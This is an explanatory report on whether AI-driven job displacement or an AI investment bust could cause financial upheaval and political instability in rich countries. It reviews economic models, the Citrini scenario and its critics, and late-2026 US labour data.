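# Could AI-driven financial upheaval destabilise rich countries?

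## What the question asks

One economic risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is that it could damage the economies of rich countries badly enough to unsettle their politics. If companies adopt AI quickly, or investors bet heavily on it, people could lose jobs, savings or access to credit. Some of them might then blame the government or the companies, and express their anger through votes, street protests or something worse.

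Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made an early version of the economic argument in a speech, the IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024). She argued that widespread use of AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and prolonged crisis. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) extends the argument to politics, with a scenario in which lost jobs increase inequality and inequality divides people into hostile camps. Gopinath called hers a risk and not a prediction, and the Forum's is explicitly a bad-case scenario. Rich countries are an interesting test because they have many office jobs and very large financial markets, which raise the danger, but also welfare states and long-established institutions, which lower it.

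### Upheaval and instability

"Financial upheaval" is a loose term for any sudden and widespread loss of income, wealth or credit, such as mass layoffs or a stock market crash. It doesn't include a single large bankruptcy or a slow squeeze on wages over twenty years.

Social instability is better treated as a scale than as something a country either has or lacks.

| Step | What happens | A rich-country example |
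|---|---|---|
| Falling trust | Fewer people believe that public institutions act fairly or competently | United States, 1964 to 1974: the share of people who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three-quarters to about a third |
| Anti-establishment votes | Parties that reject the existing political order gain ground | Germany, 2025: Alternative for Germany came second in the federal election with about a fifth of the vote |
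| Mass protest | Large numbers of people march, strike or block roads | France, 2019: strikes and marches against a pension reform |
| Political violence | People use force for political ends | United States, January 2021: a crowd stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying a presidential election |
| Breakdown of government | The state stops governing by its own rules | Germany, 1930 to 1933: chancellors without a majority ruled by emergency decree, and dictatorship followed |

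Many people would not call the second step instability. Voters who throw out the established parties are using democracy as designed, and whether that destabilises a country depends on what the winners do next. Countries also do not go through the steps in order.

Researchers' measures often cover more than one step too. Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, built an index for the IMF by counting newspaper articles that contain words such as "protest", "riot" and "revolution". That index could jump after a peaceful march or after the burning of a police station. So a claim that AI will cause "unrest" is rather vague until the person making it names a step.

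### Two triggers

AI could set off the chain if it earns less than investors expect. Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and share prices reflect hopes about what that spending will earn. Because a share is a claim on future profits, its price falls as soon as investors expect those profits to be smaller. Companies then cut their building plans, and the firms that sold them chips, concrete and electrical equipment lose orders. This has happened before with useful technology. Fortune (2026), reporting on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, lists the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com crash of 2000. In each case investors put in more money than the business could repay, and a recession followed.

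The other trigger is AI that works so well that employers need fewer people for the same work, and the workers they let go cannot find new jobs as fast as the old ones disappear. Output and profits may look strong throughout. Investors had long worried that AI would underdeliver, according to *A New Kind of AI Worry*, a commentary from the Kent Clark Center, a University of Chicago centre that polls economists. Early in 2026 some began to fear that it would overdeliver, partly because of a speculative essay by Citrini Research about mass white-collar layoffs.

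The dangers of disappointment and displacement call for different evidence. Judging the first requires financial records that show what AI companies earn, how much they have borrowed, who owns their shares and who lent them money. Judging the second requires figures on hiring, layoffs and wages, and some idea of how fast employers are handing work over to AI. The same news can make one danger less likely and the other more likely. If an AI model does an accountant's job well, shareholders in the company that built it have less reason to worry, but accountants have more.

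A fall in share prices does not by itself show which trigger caused it. Software companies' shares fell in February 2026 because investors feared that AI would succeed and take business from those companies, not because they had lost faith in it. *AI and the global economy*, by the BIS economists Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), treats the software episode as AI disrupting existing businesses, and over-optimism about AI as a separate risk.

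AI could pay off gradually, earning investors a decent return while workers have a decade or two to change occupations. Neither trigger would then occur, so the possible outcomes are not limited to AI failing and the market crashing, or AI succeeding and workers suffering.

Both could also happen together. The internet transformed business, but many of the companies whose shares soared in the 1990s still failed. AI could become good enough to replace workers while competition among its makers pushes prices so low that their investors lose money.

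A crash can also trigger layoffs that employers had been postponing. Gopinath argues that highly profitable firms can afford to buy automation and still keep the workers it makes less useful. When a downturn comes, they lay those workers off to cut costs. After the 2008 crisis, many firms automated instead of rehiring.

AI's success can also cause financial losses. *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* (Brunnermeier and Landau, 2026) describes investors trying to pull their money out of private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Blue Owl, a large manager of private credit funds, was at the centre of the retreat because it had relatively high exposure to software companies, which capable AI threatens.

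### From AI to lost jobs

Economists use "displacement" for the loss of tasks or jobs to machines, and "reinstatement" for the creation of new tasks and jobs for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a framework around these opposing effects. An insurer whose software learns to read claims needs fewer clerks, which is displacement. It may then hire people to investigate the unusual claims that the software flags, which is reinstatement. Cheaper insurance may also bring in more customers, and so more work of every kind.

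Speed matters as much as the final balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI displaces 1 percent of the workforce each year and each displaced worker needs six months to find another job. At any given moment, about half a percent of the workforce would be out of work because of AI, and few people outside the affected trades would notice. If AI instead displaced 4 percent a year and each worker needed eighteen months, the figure would be 6 percent, on top of ordinary unemployment. That would be a severe slump even if every displaced worker eventually found a job.

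Slow adoption would break this link, and so would fast reinstatement. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* presents the case that adoption will be slow because organisations need years to fit a new technology into their routines, as they did with electricity, which took decades to show its full effect. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the Kent Clark Center, similarly objected to the Citrini essay that large organisations do not change course that quickly. This objection is serious, but the comparison with electricity may overstate the delay, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while an office can start using AI over its existing internet connection.

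The first link on the financial side is simpler. It breaks if profits rise enough to justify the prices investors have paid, or if share prices fall gradually over several years instead of collapsing in a few weeks.

### From losses to spending and credit

Whether a layoff hurts anyone besides the person who loses the job depends largely on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends. Suppose a company replaces a clerk, and $1,000 that used to be wages becomes profit. If the clerk would have spent $800 of it and the shareholder spends $300, shops take in $500 less, although the company produces as much as before. But if the shareholder's other $700 finances a new factory or data centre, the spending returns in another form. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether that would happen.

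Falling share prices also reduce consumption through the wealth effect: people spend less when the things they own lose value, even if their pay has not changed. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) measure this effect using household wealth, the exposure of that wealth to shares, and the change in spending for each extra dollar of stock wealth. If households cut spending by three cents for every dollar they lose (an illustrative figure), a $10 trillion fall in the value of their shares reduces consumption by $300 billion.

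Households' exposure to share prices differs a lot between countries. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025, according to the Banque de France, whereas French households rely more on property and bank deposits. The same crash would therefore do less direct damage to spending in France, though French exporters would still lose sales in an American slump.

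How far the damage then travels depends on what sort of downturn it becomes, and people often use the names loosely.

The *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) defines an ordinary recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Most recessions are brief, and the collapse of early 2020 lasted only two months. The NBER committee that dates American recessions still counted it, because the committee weighs depth, spread and duration together.

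An equity crash is a large, fast fall in share prices, with or without a recession. Brunnermeier and Landau observe that such crashes have generally done less harm than credit collapses, except where people bought their shares with borrowed money and lenders' demands for more collateral forced them to sell. This is because a falling share price makes shareholders poorer without anyone failing to pay what they owe, whereas a borrower's default can leave the lender unable to pay its own debts.

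In a systemic banking crisis, many lenders fail or need rescue, and lending to the economy falls sharply. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, set two conditions for calling a crisis systemic. The banking system must show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the authorities must intervene on a large scale. That usually means using at least three of six measures, which include nationalising important banks, freezing deposits and guaranteeing banks' debts. Very severe losses can be enough on their own.

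The standard contrast is between the slump after the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008. According to the Basis Point Insight commentary *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*, the conventional wisdom is that a recession after an AI bust would look like the dot-com slump. Brunnermeier and Landau are less reassured, because companies are now paying for data centres with bonds and private credit, which quietly moves risk from shareholders to lenders.

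Several things would stop the first losses from causing a wider slump. Unemployment benefits keep displaced workers spending and repaying their loans. Central banks can cut interest rates and lend to banks under pressure, and governments can borrow and spend when households do not.

### From hardship to politics

People who lose income do not automatically become a political force. Some blame themselves or bad luck. Hardship turns into grievance when people think someone specific has treated them unfairly, such as the government, a technology company, the rich or immigrants. Whom they blame affects what happens next, even when the blame is misplaced, so a worker who lost a job to software may choose a candidate based on immigration policy.

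The World Economic Forum expects sharper political consequences if AI displaces managers and professionals, who have a political voice, access to the media and higher expectations of security. It imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work. The argument is reasonable, but the same people tend to have savings, qualifications and more to lose from disorder, which could soften their reaction. Generous compensation or a quick recovery would also reduce the political consequences. However, people who still have jobs may turn against AI because they fear losing them, so low unemployment alone does not prove that politics is calm.

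Grievances need organisation and opportunity to produce instability. Angry people need a party to vote for, a union or movement to march with, or, at the extreme, an armed group or a faction of the state willing to break the law. Electoral rules affect how easily a new party wins seats. Established parties can also take up the complaint themselves, and an election that changes the government may ease anger that would otherwise have led to street protests. The last two steps of the scale depend heavily on whether the courts, police and army keep to the rules. Disorder can then affect the economy in turn, because unrest may interrupt trade and put off investors, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

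### What "plausible" requires

A story in which each event leads naturally to the next feels more likely than it is. If each of four links had an even chance of holding once the previous one had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in sixteen. The real odds may not be even, and there is more than one route to the end, but multiplying the probabilities helps correct the impression. It also explains why the lower steps of the scale are much easier to reach than the upper ones. Trust may fall with little more than worry, whereas nearly everything has to go wrong before government breaks down.

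The chain is plausible only if each step is large enough to cause the next. Showing that layoffs reduce spending, for example, is not enough if the reduction is too small to cause a recession.

Answering the question also requires precedents of comparable size for the whole chain of events. The railway bubble shows that a boom in useful technology can end in a recession, but not that such a recession brings down governments. Close precedents for AI displacing workers are even harder to find, because earlier machines mostly took over other kinds of work, often over decades.

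Finally, there must be no buffer strong enough to stop the damage. The American bank failures of 2023 show how much a buffer can matter. On 9 March that year, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility, the authorities protected even deposits above the insurance limit, and the runs did not become systemic. Laeven and Valencia leave the episode out of their list of systemic crises for that reason.

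Governments that could afford to absorb an earlier shock may be less able to absorb the next one. Public debt in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 112 percent of GDP at the end of 2024, which Brunnermeier and Landau put at nearly 40 percentage points above its level before the 2008 crisis. Mass unemployment among well-paid workers would reduce tax revenue while raising spending on benefits.

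## Models in which AI layoffs shrink consumer demand

The best-known account of AI damaging the economy by succeeding is fictional. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as an investment memo from June 2028 that looks back on two years of economic trouble. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026 and credited the idea to its co-author, Alap Shah. In the preface, Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. When the memo opens, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026.

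### The Citrini scenario

The trouble begins at software companies. AI coding tools have become good enough that a competent programmer can copy the core of a commercial program in weeks. Corporate customers threaten to do this when their contracts come up for renewal, and one customer gets a 30 percent discount. The software companies respond by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, which further reduces the software companies' revenue. Many of them charge for each employee who uses the product, so a customer that lays off 15 percent of its workforce cancels 15 percent of its licences.

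AI shopping assistants then reduce middlemen's income. Travel sites, insurers, estate agents and delivery apps all make money from customers who don't compare prices, and the assistants do the comparing for them.

In Citrini's scenario, the layoffs are hurting consumer spending by 2027. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year has lost her job and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. People like her crowd into low-paid work and push down wages there too. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they expect to be next. Companies with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

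In the scenario, loan losses then turn the recession into a financial crisis. Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Defaults begin in the third quarter of 2027, and lenders mark down a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, to 58 cents on the dollar. Life insurers hold much of this debt. Regulators demand that they hold more capital against it, and in November the markets crash. Mortgages, the last loans to be affected, total about $13 trillion in America, and banks made them expecting borrowers' incomes to stay roughly the same. By June 2028 home prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year, though there is not yet a full mortgage crisis. Protesters have also blockaded the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

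Some of Citrini's arithmetic is shaky. It estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending (spending on non-essentials) by 3 to 4 percent. It also attributes about 75 percent of that spending to white-collar workers, so if 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest of the estimated fall has to come from layoffs that hit the biggest spenders hardest, or from people who keep their jobs but cut back out of fear. Citrini describes both, but the fear may fade if layoffs slow.

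The unemployment figure is also hard to believe. If white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, as Citrini assumes, raising unemployment by six percentage points through white-collar layoffs alone would put about one in eight of them out of work at the same time. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the other half of the workforce, in places such as hospitals and building sites, changes far more slowly.

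### "Ghost GDP" and the market's reaction

Citrini calls the underlying problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. When the chips replace the workers, the economy loses the workers' spending on things such as lunches and holidays.

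Taken literally, the idea conflicts with how GDP works, because whatever customers pay for output is somebody's income. Machines don't spend money, but their owners, lenders, builders and electricity suppliers can. In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Employees lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Demand falls only if those who gain the $30 million spend less of it than the employees would have. That is quite possible, but Citrini does not examine whether they would.

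The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 800 points on the Monday after Citrini published its memo, and Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the memo might have contributed. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) similarly suggested that the dip might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Investors in February 2026 had other reasons to sell, including a new round of American tariffs, so how much the memo contributed is unknown.

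The episode raises the possibility, which the memo barely mentions, that a frightening story about AI could cause some economic damage before AI does, if enough investors sell because of it. Fortune (2026) reported warnings that such panics could slow global growth, and quoted Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, on people who judge the economy by what they see on their phones. But a one-day fall is much too small to cause such damage.

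### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), released eight days after Citrini's memo, uses a mathematical model to explain why companies in the memo's loop would keep making layoffs that destroy the customers they all need. Its explanation is a demand externality, which is the revenue that other firms lose when the workers one firm has laid off spend less.

Their model has N identical firms that all sell the same product. Each firm has L tasks, and people do all of them at first. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating one task saves

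s = w − c.

The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, perhaps from a new job or from unemployment benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product that these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from the firms' combined sales.

The firms are identical and charge the same price, so they share total sales equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, s, but loses only ℓ/N in revenue, where ℓ is the total fall in sales and N is the number of firms. Its rivals lose the rest. With ten firms, the one that makes the layoff bears a tenth of the fall in sales.

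Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their operations, and they start with the easiest tasks. If α is the share of tasks that a firm has automated, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Adding up these costs gives a firm's profit:

profit = constant + L[sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²]

Here ᾱ is the average automation rate across all N firms, and the firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of it. Automating slightly more therefore changes profit, for each task, by s − ℓ/N − kα. The firm goes on until this reaches zero, which happens at

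α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Now suppose that all the firms could agree on one rate that maximised their combined profit. They would count the full loss of sales, ℓ, and would stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. (These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1, since a firm can't automate less than none of its tasks or more than all of them.)

Suppose ten firms compete and k equals the wage, w. AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. The saving is then s = 0.7w and the lost sales are ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7w = 0.35w, of which each firm bears a tenth, or 0.035w. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5 percent of its tasks. The best rate for the firms as a group is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 percent, which is 31.5 percentage points lower.

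The overshoot eliminates most of the extra profit firms could have made. At the "cooperative optimum" of 35 percent automation, each firm's profit rises by about 6 percent of its original wage bill. At 66.5 percent, it rises by only about 1 percent. Workers' total income falls by 24.5 percent in the first case and by nearly 47 percent in the second. Even the cooperative optimum is harsh on workers because it counts only the firms' profits.

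A firm that knew all this would still do best by choosing 66.5 percent, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. If it held back, it would give up the savings and still lose those sales.

If integration costs nothing, the firms may face a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose automating a task saves half the wage, w, but removes 72 percent of it from total sales, a loss shared equally by ten firms. If only one firm automates, it saves 0.5w and loses 0.072w. If all ten do, each saves 0.5w but loses 0.72w.

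More competition makes the problem worse, contrary to what economists usually expect. A monopolist bears all the lost sales its layoffs cause, so it has no reason to automate too much. In the worked example, the gap is 17.5 points with two firms and approaches 35 points as the number of firms grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries, not at dominant technology companies.

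### Which policies close the gap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies and find that only a tax on automation fully closes the gap. A policy has to change what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task, and most familiar proposals do not. The table applies their formulas to the example above.

| Policy | What it changes | Gap left, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing | 31.5 |
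| Universal basic income | Everyone's income, however much firms automate | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | All profits, by the same proportion | 31.5 |
| Workers receive all profits | Some profit returns to the firms as spending | 28.6 |
| Retraining that raises income recovery from 30 to 60 percent | Each layoff destroys fewer sales | 18.0 |
| Agreement among five of the ten firms | Members count the harm they do to each other | 17.5 for members |
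| Automation tax of 31.5 percent of the wage per task | Automating a task costs more | 0 |

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, gives people more to spend, but it doesn't change how much a firm chooses to automate, because the payment arrives whether or not that firm automates. A profit tax doesn't change the choice either. A firm that keeps 70 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible, and the same automation rate achieves it. An agreement among firms to limit automation would help if every firm joined and kept to it, but each would profit by cheating, and none can easily see how much the others have automated.

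The automation tax charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, ℓ(1 − 1/N). Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they cause others. In the example, the tax is 0.315w per automated task, which reduces the firm's saving from 0.7w to 0.385w. The firm still bears 0.035w in lost sales of its own, and it stops automating at 35 percent of tasks.

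"Only" is a little too strong, even within the model, because retraining closes the gap completely if displaced workers recover all of their lost income (η = 1). If they move to better-paid jobs (η > 1), firms automate too little, because part of the new spending goes to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this as unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

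Collecting the tax would also be hard. Firms could respond by moving the work abroad, and a tax office would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated. That isn't obvious when, for instance, a bank clerk uses an AI system to handle twice as many claims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists how to define AI actors and activities as a persistent question for such taxes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that payroll and purchasing records could give a usable estimate, and that even a rough tax would recover some of the loss.

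### Changing the assumptions

In the basic model, wages are fixed, owners spend nothing on the product, and AI is cheaper than a worker but no more productive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax all three assumptions, and the gap remains.

When wages can fall, people become cheaper relative to machines and firms automate less. If wages in the worked example fell by 20 percent and both rates were recalculated at the new wage, firms would automate about 47 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent. The gap between the two rates at that wage would still be about 25 points. Wages could fall far enough to stop automation entirely, but workers' pay would then be close to the cost of the machines, which would do little to support consumer spending.

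If the owners spent 30 percent of their profits on the product, the gap would shrink only from 31.5 points to about 30. More productive AI widens the gap, because each firm hopes to produce more and take customers from its rivals. Since every firm does the same, none of them gains any customers.

The model doesn't explain how quickly new kinds of work appear or what they pay. Its term for the income that displaced workers recover, η, covers every way they might recover it, including reinstatement, and the researcher picks its value. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to rise over time as people retrain, which would shrink the problem and the tax. But much of the disagreement among economists is about the speed of that recovery, which can't be determined from a model with one period and no new occupations.

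A more basic limit of the model as an account of recessions is that firms always produce the same quantity and sell all of it. When demand weakens, the price falls but output does not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the loss in dollars of wages and profits, without counting customers' gain from the lower price. When discussing more productive AI, they acknowledge that dollar figures understate what people gain in actual consumption. Their model is a good explanation of why firms might lay off too many people, but it would need a further mechanism to show how those layoffs lead to a slump.

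The example's assumption that workers spend half their income on the product (λ = 0.5) is also too high for any real industry, such as software or restaurants. It makes more sense if the "sector" is the whole consumer economy, but then there are thousands or millions of firms, and each bears almost none of the damage its own layoffs cause. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single sector a conservative choice, because layoffs in one industry also take customers from all the others.

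### Lower prices

Most of the economists who replied to Citrini began with AI's effect on prices. Krugman accepts that investors and workers who lose out to AI will spend less. But he argues that if AI makes companies much more productive, their prices will fall and everyone else's income will buy more. A family that saves $300 on its insurance can spend that money at a restaurant. An insurance clerk who loses their job is still worse off, but total demand need not fall. Krugman also could not think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry caused a general economic crisis. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and the recession that followed the 1990s technology boom began only when the boom ended.

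Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, uses the memo's own details to argue against it. With unemployment at 10.2 percent, most people would still have jobs. A couple who are both nurses would keep their jobs in Citrini's scenario and pay less for insurance and much else, because of the same shopping assistants that ruin the middlemen. Albrecht likewise points out that when a software company's revenue falls, its customers' costs fall too.

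The trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it as accusing Citrini of ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Like Krugman, Citadel expects higher productivity to lower costs and raise real incomes. It also proposes a natural brake, which Citrini could not find. Citadel argues that if companies everywhere automate at once, their demand for computing power will push up its price, and people will become cheaper again for some tasks.

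That brake would slow the layoffs but not remove the demand externality. In the worked example, raising the cost of AI from 30 to 65 percent of the wage cuts the automation rate from 66.5 to 31.5 percent. It also cuts the rate that would be best for the firms as a group from 35 percent to zero, so the gap between the two rates stays at 31.5 percentage points.

Tyler Cowen goes further than any of the others and answers "No" in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do. He argues that AI companies can't earn billions unless somebody buys what AI produces, and that a very large supply of goods has to sell at prices most people can afford. He also argues that falling prices make existing savings worth more, so even people without jobs could keep spending, and that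 the rich would spend more on new products. He worries instead that regions with energy and data centres will prosper and people elsewhere will not move there quickly enough, just as people were slow to leave the American Rust Belt.

Cowen is right that the income must go somewhere, but his argument works better for an economy that has adjusted than for one that is still adjusting. Prices may take months or years to fall, and a worker with no savings doesn't benefit when savings buy more. Cheaper goods don't reduce debts either, so a household that owes $3,000 a month on its mortgage still owes that much after its income halves.

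Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurts have so much debt that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence that they have that much debt. If he is wrong, the private credit defaults and troubled mortgages in Citrini's scenario matter more than its shopping assistants.

The price argument also depends on companies passing their savings on. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an economy that imports AI and pays whatever the suppliers charge. Displaced workers there can suffer "double harm". Their real wages may fall when AI is cheap, because it replaces them, and fall again if powerful suppliers later raise the price. This matters for rich countries that buy most of their AI from American companies. A good part of the income from automating a French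 or Japanese office may go abroad.

### Investment and central banks

Owners may invest the money they don't spend on consumption, and central banks can encourage this by cutting interest rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies, none of which involves a central bank. If a central bank could hold total spending steady however much firms automated, layoffs would no longer reduce firms' combined sales. The gap in the model would then disappear, although the displaced workers would still have lost their jobs.

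*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds central banks and investment to a model with the same demand externality. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save much of their income. Wages adjust slowly, so output can fall below the economy's productive capacity and people can be out of work against their will. In the numerical example, as AI takes over more tasks, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 57 percent and productive capacity rises by 10 percent.

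The outcome then depends on the central bank. If it holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, spending falls, companies have little reason to invest, and output ends up about 7 percent lower than it started. If it instead does whatever is needed to keep everyone employed, companies invest heavily in the new technology and output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. If output starts at 100, workers' income falls from 60 to about 53 in the first case and rises to about 63 in the second.

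So a similar externality can occur in a slump or a boom. Even in the boom, workers consume less at first and benefit only later, because their share of income falls immediately while the new equipment takes years to build.

Fornaro and Wolf doubt that central banks could manage this alone. Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank could then face both high inflation and a weak job market, and trying to bring inflation down would reduce employment. Once the investment boom is over, demand may be so weak that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which central banks struggle to achieve. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, since either would lower firms' costs and raise workers' income.

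They call their own perspective pessimistic. If AI speeds up scientific discovery as well as replacing workers, companies may invest more and the rich may spend more because they expect a prosperous future. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, notes that such expectations can change spending before productivity rises. But demand based on expected wealth can vanish when investors change their minds, as in the disappointment trigger.

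### How extreme the conditions must be

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas models what it would take for AI to shrink the economy. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When a machine takes over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish are now cheap. When another machine takes over the coconut picking, they have no other work to move to. They earn nothing and buy nothing, the owners already have all they want, and most of the machines sit idle.

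Imas then gives a numerical example of a larger economy, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Lower prices raise what Imas calls baseline consumption, the part that doesn't depend on current income, but only from 38 to 40. GDP drops from 100 to about 52.

The result depends heavily on that last pair of figures. If cheaper and better products raised baseline consumption from 38 to about 76, GDP would not fall, even with labour's share at 5 percent. No one has measured how people would respond to products that don't exist yet. Imas leans towards the hopeful view because people have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to video games.

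Investment could instead make up for the lost consumer demand. In a version of the model that includes investment, it would need to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep GDP at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output settles at about 37.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. For it to shrink, labour's share of income would have to collapse, owners of capital run out of things to buy, investment stall, and governments fail to respond. A government could, for example, set up a fund that gives every citizen a share of the profits, as Alaska does with its oil money. Imas takes seriously the milder possibility that weak demand will slow growth. Imas may have a conflict of interest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces Imas as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University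 of Chicago.

AI layoffs could threaten political stability even if the economy doesn't shrink, though. Imas himself warns that many people could find it terrible to lose their main source of income, even while GDP rises. An economy could grow by 3 percent a year and still leave several million former professionals in worse jobs.

These models show that the mechanism is coherent. Sensible firms can make layoffs that reduce their combined profits, and a shift of income from workers to owners can cause a slump if nothing offsets it. The models don't establish how large the effect will be, because that depends on numbers the modellers chose. Fornaro and Wolf describe their calibration as "highly speculative". *Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper that estimates the financial losses from AI displacement in the United States, shows how much such choices can change the result. It puts between $15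 trillion and $18 trillion at risk in its mildest scenario, which involves no net job losses, and between $62 trillion and $72 trillion in its most aggressive one.

The likelihood of the trap depends on how many people AI displaces, how much of their income they recover, and how soon, all of which researchers can observe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest a more specific sign, shrinking profits across an industry during mass layoffs. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so such a decline would be hard to explain without the externality they describe. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They wrote that, as of March 2026, displacement had not been large or fast enough for this sign to appear.

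## What employment and wage data show so far

By December 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, and would have to reach 10.2 percent within nineteen months to match Citrini's scenario. But hiring was weak, and pay was rising more slowly than prices. The clearest sign of possible damage from AI was that people in their early twenties were getting fewer jobs in occupations such as programming and customer service.

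### The American job market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Revisions also lowered the job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

One month's job figure is weak evidence. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which covers October, the smallest statistically significant monthly change is about 122,000 jobs. The November figure is therefore statistically indistinguishable from both no change and the gain that analysts expected. The longer trend is more informative, with employers adding an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year before October, which is slow for a country with more than 160 million workers.

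Low unemployment can coexist with weak hiring because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the same period (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The two falls are almost the same size, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed.

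If a labour force shrinks by 1 million a year and unemployment starts at 4 percent, employers could cut 960,000 jobs a year, or 80,000 a month, without raising the unemployment rate. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank quoted by Carbonaro, attributes the lower need for new jobs to an ageing workforce and to immigration. Some of the fall in the labour force may be statistical, because the bureau updates its population estimates every January and the comparison includes figures from before and after an update.

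Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the job market as "low hire, low fire". People with jobs tend to keep them, while graduates and people who have recently lost a job wait longer to find one. In October, more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

The bureau counted 441,000 people in August who had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, and 448,000 in October. If AI had caused much of the fall in the labour force by convincing people that looking for work was pointless, that number should have risen more.

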